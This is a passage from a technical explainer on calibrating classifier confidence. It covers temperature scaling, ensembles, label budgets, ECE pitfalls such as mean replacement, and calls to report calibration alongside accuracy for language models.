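As networks get larger and more accurate, one of these properties can also improve while the other gets worse. Galil and colleagues report that in DLA, a family of convolutional networks, ranking improved with size and accuracy while ECE got worse. In XCiT, a family of image transformers, ECE improved and ranking got worse.

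Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, showed that poor ranking is often easy to repair. They subtract the average logit $\mu$ from each of the network's logits $z_k$, then use the score

$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

in place of the usual confidence, choosing $p$ on labelled held-out images. No more than one image per class was enough to get large improvements.

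After this change, EfficientNet-V2-XL could reach 98% accuracy on the top 55% of its answers. The same ViT, using its ordinary confidence, reached 98% only on its top 36%. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, the change made the trade-off between errors and the share of answers kept depend almost entirely on accuracy. This supports Minderer and colleagues' advice for anyone who reviews a fixed share of cases and can make the change first. But the new score isn't a probability, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.9 would still have to calibrate it.

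### Temperature scaling and ensembles

The two errors can change separately after training. On a two-class task, temperature scaling leaves the answers and their ranking by confidence unchanged, because confidence always rises with the margin between the two logits. With more classes, this ranking can change. Suppose one image has logits of 2, 1 and −10 and another has 2, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, but at a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.58. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking of ImageNet predictions, though it sometimes made ECE worse.

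Separating calibration error from refinement error is useful during training too. In a 2025 experiment, Berta and colleagues found that the two reach their minimums at different times, so they propose choosing the model by refinement error and calibrating it afterwards. After each pass through the data, they fit a temperature and use the remaining validation loss as an estimate of refinement error. They keep the version of the model with the lowest estimate and calibrate it at the end of training. This gave a lower test loss than the usual practice of stopping at the lowest validation loss, across several architectures and types of data.

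An ensemble can improve both errors at once. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the probabilities that $M$ networks give to class 1, $\bar{p}$ their average, and $y$ the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Then

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

The ensemble's Brier score is the average score of its member networks minus the variance of their predictions, so it is never worse than that average. The gain is largest where the networks disagree most.

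Averaging also lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If eight of ten networks give class 1 a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.05, the average is 0.77. An ensemble's mean confidence can't exceed the mean confidence of its members. Lowering confidence helps when the members are overconfident, but if they are already well calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble will be underconfident.

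Mohammadzadeh and colleagues compared the two methods on seven mechanics datasets. Three were the column-stability tasks from their learning-curve experiments. In three more, the task was to predict whether an irregularly shaped column would buckle left or right. In the seventh, it was to predict which pixels in a picture of a material would lie on a crack. Only 2.88% of pixels did, so a network that never predicted a crack would be wrong on very few of them. The researchers therefore measured prediction error on this task by the overlap between predicted and true cracks.

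Averaging ten networks lowered both prediction error and ECE on all seven datasets. Temperature scaling was much less consistent. On single networks, it slightly lowered ECE on the irregular columns and raised it on the cracks. Combining it with an ensemble helped only in some cases. On the crack data, scaling each network before averaging gave a much worse result than averaging alone. The researchers suggest this may be because cracked pixels are rare.

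Part of this inconsistency may arise because some models have more miscalibration to correct than others. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranked each method by its win rate, the share of competing methods that it beat on the Brier score, and included the uncorrected model as a competitor. On two-class tasks with tabular data and older types of model, the uncorrected model had a win rate of about 0.5 and the best method only about 0.6. On two-class image tasks, the uncorrected model's win rate was below 0.2 and the best method's was above 0.8. The image result rests on only 13 experiments, compared with 832 for the older tabular models, but 20 image experiments with more classes gave a similar result.

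The mechanics study therefore shows that temperature scaling doesn't always help, even for neural networks, though it doesn't show that the method is ineffective in general. Ensembles were more reliable in that study, but they took ten times as much training and ten times as much computation per prediction.

### Whether scarce labels should go to training or recalibration

Recalibration needs labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. Because more training data had lowered both prediction and calibration error while temperature scaling had helped little, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that extra labels may be better used for training, though they acknowledge that this depends on the goal and the data available. They didn't test this by moving the labels reserved for temperature scaling into the training set.

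In the theory of logistic regression, an overconfident model's ECE falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Adding 1,000 examples to a training set of 10,000 therefore lowers ECE by about 9%. Using those 1,000 examples to fit a single temperature instead could remove most of it. However, fitting a temperature doesn't reduce prediction error, and it lowers ECE only slightly if the model is already close to calibrated.

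The number of labels also limits how flexible the correction can be. Kalampalikis and colleagues compared temperature scaling with matrix scaling, a more flexible method that recombines all the logits. Matrix scaling has 110 adjustable parameters on CIFAR-10 and 10,100 on CIFAR-100. The ECE values in this table use ten bins.

| Dataset | Held-out images | Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
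| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | None | 90.5% | 0.074 |
| | | Matrix scaling | 90.7% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | None | 65.0% | 0.266 |
| | | Temperature scaling | 65.0% | 0.189 |
| | | Matrix scaling | 46.4% | 0.502 |

Matrix scaling removed nearly all the calibration error on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where it had four parameters for every held-out image, the fit failed to converge and made both prediction error and calibration error much worse.

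Kalampalikis and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by training the network's last layer more slowly than the rest, without a separate correction. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy to 70.5% and lowered ECE to 0.080. On CIFAR-10 accuracy fell slightly, to 89.9%, and ECE was 0.053, so matrix scaling was better on both measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slower last layer, because the standard network also had a different learning rate. The researchers still used held-out images to choose the settings and the best version of each network.

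Measuring calibration on new cases requires some labels that were not used for training.

### A constant confidence can have the lowest ECE

Recalibration can also seem more effective than it is. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested a deliberately useless method called mean replacement, which uses a model's accuracy on held-out cases as its confidence in every answer. They applied it to a ViT on ImageNet, with 10,000 images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. Histogram binning, an alternative, replaces probabilities with the frequencies observed in each bin.

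| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement is the best method in the table by accuracy and ECE, but, like a base-rate forecast, it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. If the clinic applied it to model A, every answer would have a confidence of 0.92. The ECE would be zero, but the clinic would still accept every answer and pay 800.

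Log loss and the Brier score both reveal the problem here, but log loss exaggerates it. Mean replacement spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, which accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.45 log loss. If it kept the original proportions among those classes, the problem would be harder to detect from log loss, but the AUC of its confidence would still be 0.5, no better than chance.

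Berta and colleagues recommend judging a recalibration method by how much it improves a proper score. A correction based only on the model's probabilities can't reduce refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and any information the correction discards reduces that improvement. Bin-by-bin recalibration improves model A's Brier score by 0.0109, while mean replacement improves it by only 0.0009. In the *CalArena* experiments, methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

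### What to report beside accuracy

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (September 2026) argued that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They checked the public reports for nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though the report on the older GPT-4 did include them. They describe the nine as an illustration, not a complete survey.

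They argue that the obstacle is habit, since a calibration score requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks can already provide both. They want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a gap in the method. They also want each report to include the source of the confidence, such as token probabilities or stated percentages.

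One of their reasons, however, supports measuring ranking rather than calibration. They say that a calibrated model is more useful than another of equal accuracy because it flags its errors. But a model that gives every prediction the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated and flag no errors. Flagging errors requires good ranking, which they consider less useful for deployment than calibration. A comparison of the measures shows that the clinic needs both good ranking and calibration.

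| | A | A, recalibrated | A, mean replacement | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90.1% |
| ECE | 0.062 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0745 | 0.0636 | 0.0736 | 0.0781 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.5 | 0.771 |
| Cost to the clinic | 800 | 440 | 800 | 510 |

No single measure ranks the four models by cost. Even the Brier score ranks model B last, although B has the second-lowest cost. The Brier score reflects performance over all thresholds, but the clinic uses only one.

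A sufficient report therefore needs several measures. Chidambaram and Ge ask for accuracy, a calibration error, a proper score, and a reliability diagram that also shows how many predictions fall at each confidence level. It is also worth reporting average confidence and the numbers of bins and test cases used to compute the ECE. Comparing the proper score before and after recalibration shows how much of the loss can easily be removed.

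If users will check some of the answers, the report should also include a measure of how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, or the share of answers users can accept without checking at the accuracy they require. If the losses and the decision threshold are known, the most direct measure is the expected loss on cases like those the model will be used on.

The proper score should cover all the classes. Chidambaram and Ge warn that a Brier score for the chosen answer alone can be close to zero for a model that is always wrong. With 1,000 classes, such a model could give each answer it chooses a confidence of 0.002. The model's Brier score would then be 0.000004 and its ECE 0.002.

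These recommendations work for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, where answers can be marked right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense leave long free-form text as an open problem, because many replies may be acceptable and researchers have not agreed on how to define the confidence or correctness of a whole reply.
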